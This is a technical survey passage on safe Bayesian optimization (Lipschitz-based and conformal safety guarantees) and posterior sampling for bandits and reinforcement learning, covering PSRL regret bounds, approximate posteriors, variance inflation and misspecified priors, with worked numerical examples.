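The true value at $x_t$ is at least $y_t - E$, and $f$ can fall by at most $L\,d(x_t,x)$ between $x_t$ and $x$, so $f(x) \ge h$. If the limits $E$ and $L$ are both correct, every trial is safe with certainty, not just with high probability.

The Gaussian process still helps choose which safe setting to try next. A poor model can waste trials but cannot make them unsafe, so the user can set $\beta = 2$ or adjust it during the run. In a test where the kernel's length scale was four times too long, Real-β-SafeOpt broke the safety limit in some runs. That error does not affect LoSBO's guarantee. LoSBO also did best in the table, probably because it could use aggressive bounds to explore without relying on them to judge safety.

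In the comparison, LoSBO had information that a real user would lack. Fiedler and colleagues measured each function's steepest slope on a fine grid, added 10%, and gave the result to the algorithms as $L$. They also drew the noise from a range with a known limit and set $E$ to twice that limit. The proof predicts the observed absence of violations under these conditions, but the experiment does not show what would happen if $L$ were wrong.

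Setting $L$ too low could be dangerous. Suppose a trial returns 1, the safety threshold is 0, and $E = 0.2$. If the user sets $L$ to 4, LoSBO treats every setting within 0.2 of that trial as safe. If the true slope can reach 8, the value at the edge of that range could be as low as −0.8. Setting $L$ to 40 would be safe but would shrink the range to 0.02, so progress would be very slow. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) cautions that finding an upper limit on the slope is not trivial in practice.

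Still, an engineer has a better chance of judging a limit on slope than an RKHS norm. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue this for controllers tuned on a running machine, which a bad setting can make unstable. They suggest deriving the slope limit from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation, and note that control engineers already often assume limits on slope and noise. The paper reuses the 2024 experiments, so it adds an argument about which assumptions engineers can check, but no new evidence from a physical machine.

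SafeOpt has a proof that, under further conditions, it will find the best safely reachable setting. Fiedler and colleagues have no such proof for LoSBO and suspect that it fails to explore properly in some unusual cases, although they saw no such case in their tests.

Both algorithms search a grid, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of settings grows. With 100 values for each setting, three settings give a million combinations and ten give $10^{20}$. A variant called LoS-GP-UCB avoids the grid. Its safe set is a collection of balls around combinations it has already tried, and it searches inside each ball for the most promising next trial. It did only slightly worse than LoSBO on functions of one setting, and Fiedler and colleagues also ran it on a function of ten settings.

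### Allowing a limited share of unsafe trials

If a user cannot justify a limit on either the norm or the slope, no method can guarantee that every new setting it tries will be safe. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) instead guarantees that at most a chosen fraction $\alpha$ of the trials will be unsafe. This guarantee holds for any function when the agent can observe without noise whether each trial was safe.

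Their method adjusts $\beta$ in response to its own record. It keeps a running score $e_t$, which it updates after each trial by

$$e_{t+1} = e_t + \eta\,(u_t - \alpha'),$$

where $u_t$ is 1 if the trial was unsafe and 0 otherwise, $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment, and $\alpha'$ is a target the method calculates from $\alpha$ and the number of trials. The score determines the nominal coverage of the bounds. At 0.95, $\beta$ is about 2. At 1 or more, $\beta$ is infinite and the agent returns to the settings it knew were safe at the start. Those settings cannot add to the count of violations, so the agent can always stay within its allowance.

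Suppose the agent has 20 trials, a limit of 10%, $\eta = 2$ and a starting score of 0. The formula then gives $\alpha' = 0.026$. If the first trial is unsafe, the score jumps to 1.95 and falls by only 0.05 after each safe trial, so the agent spends the remaining 19 trials on its original safe settings. Until a violation occurs, however, the score stays at or below 0 and $\beta$ is zero, so the agent relies on the predicted mean with no margin for error and is much bolder than SafeOpt.

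With the correct kernel and norm, the two methods performed about equally well over 20 trials. The conformal method reached 84.5% of the best achievable value and SafeOpt about 83%. Zhang and colleagues also ran both for 50 trials with a kernel whose length scale was three times too long. The conformal method kept the share of trials so far that were unsafe within its 30% limit throughout, while SafeOpt exceeded 30% for a substantial part of the run. The conformal method also reached a higher share of the best value, 97.5% against SafeOpt's 94.5%.

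When safety measurements are noisy, the method again needs an assumption, because the user must know, or estimate from samples, how often the noise makes an unsafe setting look safe. The method allows for this by adding a margin to the threshold, and its limit on violations holds with a chosen probability instead of with certainty.

The guarantee limits how often trials are unsafe, regardless of how bad they are. That suits another of Zhang and colleagues' tests, in which an unsafe trial was a movie recommendation that the user rated below 4 out of 5. It would also suit a robot that can fall over without damage. But if 10% of the settings tried on a medical device could injure the patient, the method would meet its guarantee and still fail at the purpose for which Sui and colleagues designed SafeOpt.

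## Planning with one model sampled from the posterior

SafeOpt and related methods restrict which actions an agent may try. An agent also needs to try actions that look slightly worse than its current favourite, because a few of them will turn out to be better. With posterior sampling, the agent sometimes tries these actions because it follows the best plan under a randomly drawn model, and that plan may be best only if an uncertain guess in the model is right.

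### Thompson's rule

*A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) traces the method to a 1933 paper by William Thompson on medical trials, where doctors want to treat each patient well while learning which treatment is best. In a bandit problem, the agent draws one success rate for each arm from its posterior, pulls the arm with the highest draw, and updates its beliefs. Its chance of pulling an arm therefore equals the posterior probability that the arm is best.

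Suppose arm 1 has succeeded on 60 of 100 tries, arm 2 is untried, and the agent started with a uniform prior on each arm's success rate. Arm 1's expected rate is now 61/102, or about 0.60, and arm 2's is 0.50. The draw for arm 2 is uniform between 0 and 1, so it beats a draw of $\theta$ for arm 1 with probability $1-\theta$. Averaged over the draws for arm 1, this is 41/102, so the agent tries arm 2 with probability about 0.40.

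If arm 2 fails $n$ times in a row while arm 1's record stays the same, the probability becomes

$$\prod_{i=0}^{n} \frac{41+i}{102+i}.$$

This probability is 0.16 after one failure, 0.03 after three, and about 1 in 11,000 after ten. If the first pull succeeds instead, it rises to 0.64. An arm that always failed would get six or seven pulls in the next thousand rounds, losing about 4 in reward.

The optimistic rule described earlier tries arm 2 immediately, because arm 2's rate could still be close to 1. The pessimistic rule never tries it, because arm 2's plausible range starts at 0 while arm 1's starts at about 0.5, and pulling arm 1 produces no evidence that could reverse that order.

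Researchers largely neglected Thompson's rule until Scott in 2010 and Chapelle and Li in 2011 found that it performed as well as the best methods then available. Proofs that it performs well in bandit problems followed within a few years.

### One sample for each episode

Malcolm Strens extended the idea to problems with many states in 2000, under the name "Bayesian dynamic programming". He offered it as a heuristic, without a guarantee. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, proved the first regret bound for it and renamed it posterior sampling for reinforcement learning, or PSRL. The algorithm repeats four steps:

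1. Draw one model from the posterior at the start of an episode.
2. Compute the best policy for that model, as if it were the true one.
3. Follow this policy until the episode ends.
4. Update the posterior with the states and rewards observed.

With a finite number of states, the usual prior for the transition probabilities is a Dirichlet distribution. The agent updates this distribution by adding one to a count whenever it sees a transition, and can easily draw a model from it.

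The agent keeps the same model for the whole episode because rewards may be many steps away. Suppose a chain of states takes 20 steps to cross, an episode lasts exactly 20 steps, and each step to the right carries a small penalty. The agent's posterior puts probability 1/2 on a large reward at the far end. If the agent draws one model per episode, it crosses the whole chain with probability 1/2. If it draws a new model before every step, it moves right with probability 1/2 each time, so its chance of reaching the far end is $(1/2)^{20}$, or about one in a million per episode. It learns nothing about the reward from the episodes in which it falls short.

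Osband and Van Roy (2017) point out in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* that some earlier experiments compared new algorithms with a version of posterior sampling that redrew its model at every step. These comparisons made posterior sampling look worse than it is.

Osband and colleagues compared PSRL with UCRL2, a leading optimistic algorithm, on RiverSwim, a standard problem with six states in a row. The agent can swim left with the current, which always works and leads to a small reward, or right, which often fails but leads to a much larger one. Over 10,000 steps, with a reset every 20 steps, PSRL's total regret was about 69 and UCRL2's was 1,260. Without resets, the figures were 106 and 3,640. PSRL also had lower regret on random MDPs with ten states and five actions, by factors of about 6 with resets and 15 without. The random MDPs were drawn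 from the agent's own prior, which favours a Bayesian method, but RiverSwim was not.

### Regret as prediction error

Regret is hard to analyse because it involves the best policy for the true model, which the agent never sees. PSRL's proof removes that policy by using the fact that, given everything the agent has seen before an episode, the true model $m^*$ and the sampled model $m_k$ both follow the posterior distribution. Any quantity that depends on a single model therefore has the same average for both.

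Let $V^*_m$ be the best value achievable under model $m$, and let $\pi_k$ be the best policy for the sampled model, so that $V_{m_k}(\pi_k) = V^*_{m_k}$. The regret in episode $k$ is then

$$V^*_{m^*} - V_{m^*}(\pi_k) = \left[V^*_{m^*} - V^*_{m_k}\right] + \left[V_{m_k}(\pi_k) - V_{m^*}(\pi_k)\right].$$

The first bracket averages zero because the best value depends on a single model. The expected regret therefore equals the average of the second bracket, which is how much the sampled model overestimates the value of the policy the agent follows.

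We can check this in the bandit example by treating arm 1's rate as exactly 0.6. Arm 2 is better with probability 0.4, and its rate then averages 0.8, so the better arm's true rate averages 0.68. The agent pulls arm 2 with probability 0.4 and gets 0.5 from it on average, so it earns 0.56 overall and its expected regret is 0.12. The expected prediction error is the same. The agent makes no error about arm 1, but when it picks arm 2, the sampled rate averages 0.8 and the true rate averages 0.5. This average overestimate of 0.3, multiplied by the 0.4 probability of picking arm 2, gives 0.12.

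In an MDP, the overestimate is a sum of one-step errors in rewards and transition probabilities, taken only over the states and actions the agent visits. Each visit also supplies data that correct these errors. After $n$ visits to a state-action pair, its typical error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Ignoring the constant, these errors sum to at most $2\sqrt{n}$ over $n$ visits. If the agent spreads $T$ steps evenly over $S$ states and $A$ actions, the total is about $2\sqrt{SAT}$, and an uneven spread gives less. The average regret per step therefore shrinks toward zero as $T$ grows.

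The argument assumes that the true model is drawn from the agent's prior, since otherwise the true and sampled models do not have the same distribution. It also requires exact samples from the posterior, an exact solution for each sampled model, and episodes that reset the agent or some other condition with the same effect. Each of these assumptions can fail in practice.

A slightly wrong prior does less harm than this suggests. Osband and colleagues show that for any group of models with prior probability $q$, the average regret over that group is at most $1/q$ times the Bayesian regret. If the true model belongs to a group with a prior probability of 1%, the bound is a hundred times the Bayesian regret, but it still ensures that the loss per step, averaged over the group, goes to zero. The bound does not apply to a group with zero prior probability.

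### How large the regret can be

Osband and colleagues bounded the Bayesian regret by a constant times $HS\sqrt{AT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. Such a bound describes how regret grows, but is often a poor estimate of its size. On RiverSwim, their explicit formula gives a bound of about 318,000 for a run of 10,000 steps. The agent can lose at most 1 per step, so its regret can't exceed 10,000, and the measured regret was 69.

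Osband and Van Roy improved the bound by a factor of $\sqrt{S}$, to $H\sqrt{SAT}$, for priors that treat each state and action independently and use Dirichlet distributions for the transitions. The average regret per episode falls with the square root of the number of episodes, so a problem with 100 states needs only a hundredth as many episodes to reach the same guarantee. They conjectured that the true rate was lower still, at $\sqrt{HSAT}$. They reasoned that an episode can't go as badly as possible at every step, because one disastrous transition leaves no further reward to lose.

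In September 2026, Goo and Hong proved the rate $H\sqrt{SAT}$ for every prior, including priors in which learning about one state changes the agent's beliefs about others. Their theorem also allows the rules of the problem to differ from step to step within an episode. No algorithm can have a better worst-case rate for that larger class of problems, up to logarithmic factors, so plain PSRL is optimal there. If the rules stay the same at every step, the bound is a factor of $\sqrt{H}$ above the best possible rate, and it is also higher than the rate Osband and Van Roy conjectured for that case.

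Correlated beliefs make the proof difficult. Let $P_k$ and $P^*$ be the sampled and true transition probabilities for some state and action, and $V_k$ and $V^*$ the best values of the next states under each model. The error to control is $(P_k - P^*)V_k$. If $V_k$ were fixed in advance, the errors in the probabilities would partly cancel when averaged. But $V_k$ comes from the same sample as $P_k$, so a sample that exaggerates the chance of reaching a state may also exaggerate what that state is worth. Guarding against every possible $V_k$ is what brought in the extra $\sqrt{S}$ in earlier proofs. Goo and Hong insert the observed frequencies $\hat p$ between the two models:

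$$(P_k - P^*)V_k = (P_k - \hat p)V_k + (\hat p - P^*)V^* + (\hat p - P^*)(V_k - V^*).$$

The first two terms each compare one model with the data, using that model's own values. Those values are fixed once the model is fixed, so the errors cancel. Only the last term needs a looser bound that holds for all possible values, and that term is a product of two differences that both shrink as the agent learns.

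The proof also leaves a term of about $S^2AH^2$, which grows with time only through logarithmic factors. With ten states, five actions and 20 steps per episode, this term is 200,000, and the main term overtakes it only after about 100,000 episodes. The result settles how PSRL behaves in the long run, but its early learning is less well understood.

### Sampling compared with optimism

Optimism was the standard approach to exploration before PSRL, and most algorithms with good guarantees still use it. At the start of each episode, an optimistic agent builds a set of plausible models and searches for the combination of policy and model with the highest predicted return. The agent then either gets that return or learns that the model was wrong. Robust planning instead evaluates each policy under the worst plausible model.

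Osband and Van Roy prove that posterior sampling can do almost as well as optimism. Suppose an optimistic algorithm has a regret bound that holds with high probability for every model. Suppose also that the bound has the usual proof, in which the plausible set contains the true model, so the highest return predicted by any model in the set is at least the best true return, and the remaining error shrinks with data. Then PSRL's Bayesian regret is at most twice that bound plus 2. PSRL doesn't need to know the plausible set, so the result also covers optimistic algorithms that are too slow to run or haven't been invented yet.

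The theorem compares PSRL only with the optimistic algorithm's bound, and the algorithm may do much better than its bound. The theorem also excludes some of the best optimistic methods. Goo and Hong point out that UCBVI, which has the optimal worst-case rate, adds a bonus to each value estimate, so the resulting values may not match any single model. UCBVI's guarantee therefore does not carry over to PSRL, which is why they needed a new proof.

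Optimism's practical weakness is that it adds up favourable errors. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to any of 100 states, and the agent is unsure of each state's reward by about 0.2. An algorithm such as UCRL2, which sets a separate range for each state and action, assumes all 100 rewards are at the top of their ranges and so overestimates the action by 0.2. In a sampled model, some rewards are too high and others too low, so the average is typically off by only 0.02. The rectangular planners described earlier make the same mistake in the other direction, by adding up dangers that rarely or never occur together.

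An optimistic agent could use a rounder set that leaves out such improbable combinations, but searching it may be impractical. In a related class of bandits, finding the most optimistic choice within an elliptical set can be NP-hard. PSRL avoids this search by solving one ordinary MDP per episode, whatever the shape of the uncertainty. It must first sample that MDP from the posterior, which is easy with Dirichlet priors, but Goo and Hong acknowledge that it may be difficult with a general prior.

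Osband and Van Roy tested these ideas on chains of $N$ states with $N$ steps per episode. Only the policy that goes right at every step earns any reward on average, so an agent exploring at random needs about $2^N$ episodes to learn it. They ran each algorithm ten times on chains of up to 100 states, for up to ten million episodes, and counted the episodes it needed before its average regret fell to 0.1. Besides UCRL2 and PSRL, they tested Gaussian PSRL, which adds independent random noise to each value estimate instead of drawing a coherent model.

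| Algorithm | Regret bound | Predicted learning time | Effect of doubling the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | $HS\sqrt{AT}$ | $N^5$ | 32 times longer |
| Gaussian PSRL | $H\sqrt{SAT}$ | $N^4$ | 16 times longer |
| PSRL | $\sqrt{HSAT}$ (conjectured) | $N^3$ | 8 times longer |

The measured learning times matched these predictions almost exactly, and both sampling methods found the best policy in every run. Osband and Van Roy chose the chains to be as hard as possible rather than drawing them from the agent's prior, so these results are good evidence that PSRL tolerates a vague but wrong prior on problems of this kind. Changing the prior by several orders of magnitude made little difference on a chain of ten states, except that some runs failed when the prior made the agent too confident in its first few observations of reward.

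Optimistic algorithms often do better in practice with smaller plausible sets than their proofs require, so Osband and Van Roy also tried shrinking the sets to as little as 1% of their original size. This sometimes helped, but learning time still grew just as quickly with the length of the chain, and some runs never converged when the sets were shrunk aggressively.

PSRL beat UCRL2 by a wide margin in these tests. They are weaker evidence against optimism in general, since newer optimistic methods have better guarantees. *Q-learning with Posterior Sampling* (Agrawal, Agrawal and Azati, 2025) presents an algorithm that learns the value of each action directly, without a model, and samples those values from normal distributions. Sampling again did better than an optimistic method in a chain experiment, but the algorithm's worst-case bound is weaker, at $H^2\sqrt{SAT}$ compared with $H\sqrt{SAT}$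 for the best optimistic method of the same type.

The version covered by the proof also explores far more than seems sensible. After $n$ visits, it draws values with a variance of $64H^3/(n+1)$. With ten steps per episode and 100 visits, the standard deviation is about 25, even though no actual value can exceed 10. The experiments used a simpler version that the proof does not cover.

### Learning without resets

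Many agents, such as those running a power plant or a website, operate without ever returning to a starting state. The usual aim is a high average reward per step over the long run. No algorithm can guarantee low regret if a mistake can have permanent consequences, so proofs assume that the agent can always recover. *No-Regret Thompson Sampling for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2025) lists several such conditions. A common one is a finite diameter $D$, which means that a suitable policy can take the agent from any state to any other in at most $D$ steps on average.

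Without episodes, the designer has to decide when the agent should draw a new model. If it draws too often, it may never follow a plan long enough to benefit from it, and it may lose some reward with each switch. If it draws too rarely, it wastes time on plans that the data already contradict. UCRL2 replans whenever the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled since the last plan, so it replans less often as it learns more. In 2015, Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári published a proof for a version of PSRL that also used the data to decide when to draw a new model.

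Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*, found an error in that proof. Their counterexample has one state and one action, which gives a reward of either 1 at every step or 0 at every step, with equal probability. The agent samples a new model after its first reward or after 1,000 steps, whichever comes first. A wrong sample therefore lasts one step if the action gives a reward and all 1,000 steps if it doesn't. Over 1,000 steps, the sampled models predict almost 250 more total reward on average than the agent receives, whereas the proof requires the two to be equal. The sampled and true models have the same distribution when the agent draws the sample, but samples that overestimate the reward stay in use longer.

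The agent in this example has no choice to make, so its regret is zero. The example refutes a step in the proof but leaves open whether the theorem is true.

Xu, Dong and Van Roy (2022), in *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments*, avoid the problem by drawing new models at times that don't depend on what happens. At each step, their agent draws a new model with probability $1-\gamma$ and otherwise keeps the old one. It plans with $\gamma$ as its discount factor because the discounted return then equals, on average, the total reward it collects before the next draw. Their regret bound is $\tau S\sqrt{AT}$, where $\tau$ measures how long the average reward takes to settle. The bound requires an average of $\sqrt{T/(SA)}$ steps between draws, or about 141 for a run of a million steps with ten states and five actions. The prior must also rule out models in which $\tau$ exceeds a known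 limit or the agent can't recover from its mistakes.

All these bounds for PSRL are averages over the prior. Proving a guarantee for every individual model has generally required changing the algorithm. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* names several methods that combine sampling with optimism for this purpose. The best-known result without episodes comes from Agrawal and Jia, whose algorithm draws many sets of transition probabilities for each state and action from a widened posterior and lets the planner use whichever is most favourable. With only one draw, the agent might underrate the best policy, and more favourable draws in other models cannot offset this error when the guarantee is for a single fixed model.

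The main result of the conference version, *Optimistic posterior sampling for reinforcement learning* (Agrawal and Jia, 2017), was a bound of $D\sqrt{SAT}$ for sufficiently long runs, which improved on UCRL2's by a factor of $\sqrt{S}$. The journal version (Agrawal and Jia, 2022) gives $DS\sqrt{AT}$, the same order as UCRL2's bound. For a problem with 25 states, this guarantee is five times weaker than the earlier one. The case for this algorithm over UCRL2 is now that it is easier to compute, since it works with any standard method for solving MDPs. Agrawal and Jia also say it is unclear whether the algorithm needs the extra samples or only the proof does.

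*Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (2026) proves that PSRL's regret grows more slowly than time even when the states are continuous and unbounded, as with a vehicle's position on an endless road.

### Neither Bayes-optimal nor risk-averse

Osband and colleagues dropped Strens's name for the method because PSRL is neither Bayes-optimal nor a direct approximation of the Bayes-optimal policy. A Bayes-optimal agent considers how much time it has left to use what it learns. In the example with 60 successes in 100 tries, it would try arm 2 immediately if four or more pulls remained, and never if three or fewer did. Posterior sampling tries arm 2 first with probability 0.40 in either case. Trying arm 2 on the last pull is a waste, and with thousands of pulls left, any delay in trying it is unnecessary, though short.

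The difference is much larger when the agent can give up reward to get information. Suppose a prize lies behind the same one of 100 doors in every episode, and in each episode the agent can either open one door or instead read a sign that tells it which door to open. With many episodes ahead, the Bayes-optimal agent reads the sign and loses one prize. In any sampled model, the prize has a definite location, so the best policy is to open that door, and reading the sign has no benefit. PSRL therefore never reads it and opens about 50 wrong doors on average before it finds the prize.

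Posterior sampling isn't cautious either, since uncertainty about an action makes the agent more likely to choose it. If arm 2 had paid on 500 of 1,000 tries, its expected rate would still be 0.5, but the agent would pull it only about 3% of the time instead of 40%. A risk-averse agent would instead prefer the arm it knew more about.

The agent does account for harm within the model it samples. If every failure of arm 2 carried a penalty of 1,000, the agent would pull that arm only after sampling a success rate above 0.9996, which would happen about 1 time in 2,500. But it ignores harm in the models it did not sample, so the agent choosing among Bold, Middle and Cautious would play Bold 90% of the time however much Bold lost under model C. A designer who wants caution has to add it separately, for instance by limiting which policies the agent may follow. Goo and Hong list constrained problems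 of this kind among the extensions of PSRL.

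## When posterior sampling fails

The regret bounds for posterior sampling require exact samples, the right prior and a true model among the candidates. An agent built on neural networks usually meets none of these conditions. In some worst-case examples, even a slight violation leads to linear regret, meaning the agent keeps losing reward at a constant rate however much data it collects. The failures researchers have measured in working systems are milder.

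### Samples from an approximate posterior

An approximate posterior can be too wide or too narrow. *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke, 2019) compares both errors in a bandit where arm 1 has a mean reward of 0.6 and arm 2 has a mean reward of 0.5. The agent's prior wrongly favors arm 2, with a mean of 0.1 for arm 1 and 0.9 for arm 2, and a standard deviation of 0.5 for each. One version of the agent samples from the exact posterior, and the other two multiply the posterior's standard deviation by 4.5 and 0.3 respectively. Over 100 rounds, both approximations had higher average regret than exact sampling.

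Once the agent has learned that arm 2's average reward is about 0.5, it tries arm 1 only when its sample for arm 1 exceeds 0.5. The probability of this each round is 21% with exact sampling, 43% with the wide approximation and 0.4% with the narrow one. The narrow agent would wait about 260 rounds on average before trying arm 1, the better arm, but the experiment lasted only 100. The wide agent finds arm 1 quickly but keeps going back to arm 2.

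Phan and colleagues then found that keeping the approximation error below a small constant does not guarantee that the average loss per round goes to zero. The way the agent fails depends on the error measure. Let $\Pi$ be the exact posterior and $Q$ the approximation. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\Pi \,\|\, Q)$ is large if $Q$ assigns almost no probability to something that is likely under $\Pi$. The reverse, $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, \Pi)$, is large if $\Pi$ assigns almost no probability to something that is likely under $Q$.

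Suppose only $\mathrm{KL}(\Pi \,\|\, Q)$ is bounded, and the posterior is practically certain that arm 1 is better. An approximation that still gives arm 2 a 1% chance of being better has an error of $-\ln 0.99$, or about 0.01. The agent can then pull the wrong arm in 1% of rounds forever. If the arms' mean rewards differ by 0.1, it loses about 1,000 in expected reward over a million rounds. Phan and colleagues prove that linear regret is possible for any constant bound on this error, but the loss per round shrinks as the bound does, so a very small error may be tolerable.

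When only $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, \Pi)$ is bounded, the agent can fail to ever pull the better arm. Suppose the posterior gives arm 2 a 99% chance of being better, and pulling arm 2 reveals nothing about the difference between the arms. An approximation that drops the remaining 1% again has an error of about 0.01. The agent then never pulls arm 1, so the posterior stays at 99% and the error stays within the bound. If arm 1 is better, the agent loses the full difference in every round. An exact sampler would try arm 1 about once every hundred rounds and soon learn that it is better.

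Phan and colleagues repair this second kind of failure with forced exploration. In round $t$, the agent picks an arm at random with a small probability $p_t$, which must shrink to zero but slowly enough that the random pulls never stop. With $p_t = 1/t$, this means about 14 random pulls in the first million rounds. Because the agent keeps trying every arm, the posterior eventually becomes certain of the best one, and the approximation must become certain of it too to stay within the permitted error. If the posterior gives the wrong arm a one-in-a-million chance of being best, an approximation that gives it 10% has an error of about 1.06. If the approximation stays at 10%, this error grows without limit as the posterior becomes more certain. The repair therefore works even when the permitted error is large, although the theorem puts no bound on how long it takes.

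Forced exploration does not help an agent that already explores too much. In the two-armed example, an exact sampler did just as well with the data collected by the wide approximation as with its own, so the problem was the sampling, not the data. Phan and colleagues tested two common approximations on a bandit with 50 arms: an ensemble of five models and a variational method that ignores correlations between arms. Here, both approximations collected data that misled even an exact sampler, and forced exploration reduced their regret. This is evidence that ordinary approximations can underexplore, not just ones built to fail.

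Huang, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Bayesian Upper Confidence Bound with Approximate Inference for Bandit Problems*, prove that limiting the error in both directions allows regret of about $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, without any forced exploration. Their agent picks the arm whose approximate posterior has the highest upper quantile, rather than sampling from the posterior. The quantile level rises toward 100% over time. They stress that the examples of linear regret are worst cases and do not show that approximate sampling fails on average. An agent that cannot compute its posterior usually cannot check either kind of error.

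### Small biases in many dimensions

In a linear bandit, each action is a list of $d$ numbers, and its average reward is a weighted sum of those numbers with unknown weights. For example, a shop could describe each product by $d$ features and learn how much customers value each feature. If posterior sampling draws the weights from a normal distribution, its Bayesian regret is at most about $d\sqrt{T}$, which is the best possible rate. To prove a guarantee for every fixed set of weights, however, researchers had to multiply the standard deviation of the samples by about $\sqrt{d}$. This change, called variance inflation, made the bound $\sqrt{d}$ times larger.

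*On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling* (Hamidi and Bayati, 2020) settled an open question by showing that inflation is necessary and not just a way to make the proof easier. It constructed problems in which the agent has a slightly wrong prior or a wrong idea of how noisy its observations are. Without inflation, the agent has linear regret in these problems for a time that grows exponentially with $d$.

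In one construction, the weights come in pairs. The agent observes each weight once, then observes one weight from each pair again, usually the one that looked higher. It believes the noise has the same variance as the weights, so it estimates a weight as half the reading after one observation and two thirds of the average reading after two. If there is actually no noise, the second reading moves the estimate from half the true weight to two thirds of it. Because the agent mostly rechecks the higher weight in each pair, this raises its estimates by 0.054 per pair on average. With the noise it expected, some high first readings would have been due to luck, and lower second readings would have cancelled this average rise exactly.

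From then on, the agent can either do nothing in each round, which gives a reward of 0 and leaves its beliefs unchanged, or take an action A, which gives a reward of minus the sum of all the weights divided by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of pairs. With 10,000 pairs, the small biases make A look worse by $0.054 \times \sqrt{10{,}000}$, or 5.4. Suppose A is really worth 1.4. The agent's estimate is then about −4.6, and its samples of A's value have a standard deviation of only 0.9, so it tries A about once in four million rounds. The wait grows exponentially because the bias grows with $\sqrt{n}$ while the spread of the samples stays the same.

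Inflation solves the problem by widening the distribution that the agent samples from. With 20,000 weights, the standard deviation grows by a factor of about 141, so the agent tries A in almost half of the rounds.

Hamidi and Bayati's result is surprising because better data cause the failure. The construction fixes every choice in advance, so it doesn't need an opponent who reacts to the agent. A second construction offers the same three actions in every round. But the failure requires a great many dimensions. With 100 pairs instead of 10,000, the same calculation gives an estimate of about 0.3 for A, and the agent tries A in most rounds.

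Their other simulations also suggest that posterior sampling without inflation is less likely to fail on ordinary problems. With 50 dimensions and 100 random actions to choose from in each round, the uninflated agent did well, and full inflation increased regret considerably. Hamidi and Bayati prove that much milder inflation is enough if the best action varies in direction from round to round and the agent's uncertainty is not concentrated in a few directions. An agent that used mild inflation when its uncertainty met this condition, and full inflation otherwise, did nearly as well as the uninflated one.

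### Inflation as a tempered posterior

Variance inflation began as a device for making proofs work. Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling*, give it a statistical meaning. They replace the ordinary posterior with a tempered one,

$$p_\alpha(\theta \mid D) \propto p(\theta)\, p(D \mid \theta)^{\alpha},$$

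where $\theta$ is the set of weights and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. The agent updates its beliefs as usual but gives each observation only a fraction $\alpha$ of its normal weight. With $\alpha = 1/50$, for example, 5,000 observations count as 100, and the standard deviation is about seven times as large.

For a fixed $\alpha$, the regret bound grows exponentially with the number of dimensions because optimistic samples become rarer. Setting $\alpha = 1/d$ removes this growth and gives a bound of about $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$, the same as for the inflated algorithm. The algorithm is not new, but earlier proofs relied on normally distributed samples, and this proof covers a wide range of priors and reward distributions.

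Jaiswal and colleagues also prove that tempering can increase regret. Suppose an agent sets $d$ switches to +1 or −1 in every round, without knowing which setting of each is correct. A correct setting raises the reward by $\sqrt{d/T}$, and a wrong one lowers it by the same amount. With $\alpha = 1/d$, the agent treats $T$ observations as $T/d$, so even at the end of the run its uncertainty about each effect is about $\sqrt{d/T}$, as large as the effect itself. It therefore sets a sizeable share of the switches wrongly in every round. Each mistake loses $2\sqrt{d/T}$ of reward, so the total regret over $d$ switches and $T$ rounds is proportional to $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$. An untempered agent's uncertainty would fall to about $1/\sqrt{T}$, which is small enough for it to set most of the switches correctly.

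Full inflation thus protects the agent from rare but very long failures, but makes it slower on problems where it would not have failed anyway. The known failures require a wrong prior or noise level, and usually thousands of dimensions, so a designer with a moderate number of features and a reasonable prior has little reason to use full inflation. Feel-Good Thompson sampling, which shifts the posterior toward models that predict high rewards, may be a better option. Jaiswal and colleagues report that its regret bound has the best possible rate.

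Inflating the variance can also help people analyse the data afterwards. If two treatments in a trial are equally good, ordinary Thompson sampling may split the patients between them very unevenly, depending on early luck. Standard confidence intervals can then be wrong. *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (Yan and Zhong, 2026) proves that either inflating the variance or adding a bonus to each arm's average makes the agent split its pulls evenly among the best arms, so the usual intervals are valid in large samples. The inflation factor has to grow over time, but it can grow extremely slowly, so the extra regret is small.

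### A wrong prior over a short run

An agent has less chance to recover from a poor prior when it makes only a few decisions. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, give the example of a news website that recommends articles to a new visitor, who may leave after seeing a handful. They prove that Thompson sampling with the wrong prior earns at most

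$$2H^2 \varepsilon B$$

less than it would with the right one. Here $H$ is the number of rounds, $\varepsilon$ is the total variation distance between the two priors, and $B$ is the largest possible gap between the average rewards of any two arms.

With 20 rounds and average rewards between 0 and 1, an error of $\varepsilon = 0.001$ reduces the total expected reward by at most 0.8 out of a possible 20. At $\varepsilon = 0.025$, the limit reaches 20, the largest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing. The number of rounds, $H$, is squared because a longer run gives the two agents more chances to choose differently and more rounds in which to lose reward afterward. The chance that they ever diverge is at most $2H\varepsilon$, and once they do, their average rewards can differ by up to $B$ in every round.

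Simchowitz and colleagues found priors for which the loss is about $H^2\varepsilon/2$, so any general bound can be improved by at most a constant factor. These examples need many more arms than rounds, so the agent relies heavily on its prior to choose which arms to try. With only a few arms, ordinary regret bounds limit the loss.

The result also implies that Thompson sampling is stable, in that a small change in beliefs produces an equally small change in the probability of each action. This is a strength, since a rule that always tries an arm if the prior gives it any chance of being best could behave completely differently after a tiny change in the prior. Variants that draw $k$ models and act on the most favourable are less stable, and in the worst case they are $k$ times as sensitive to the prior.

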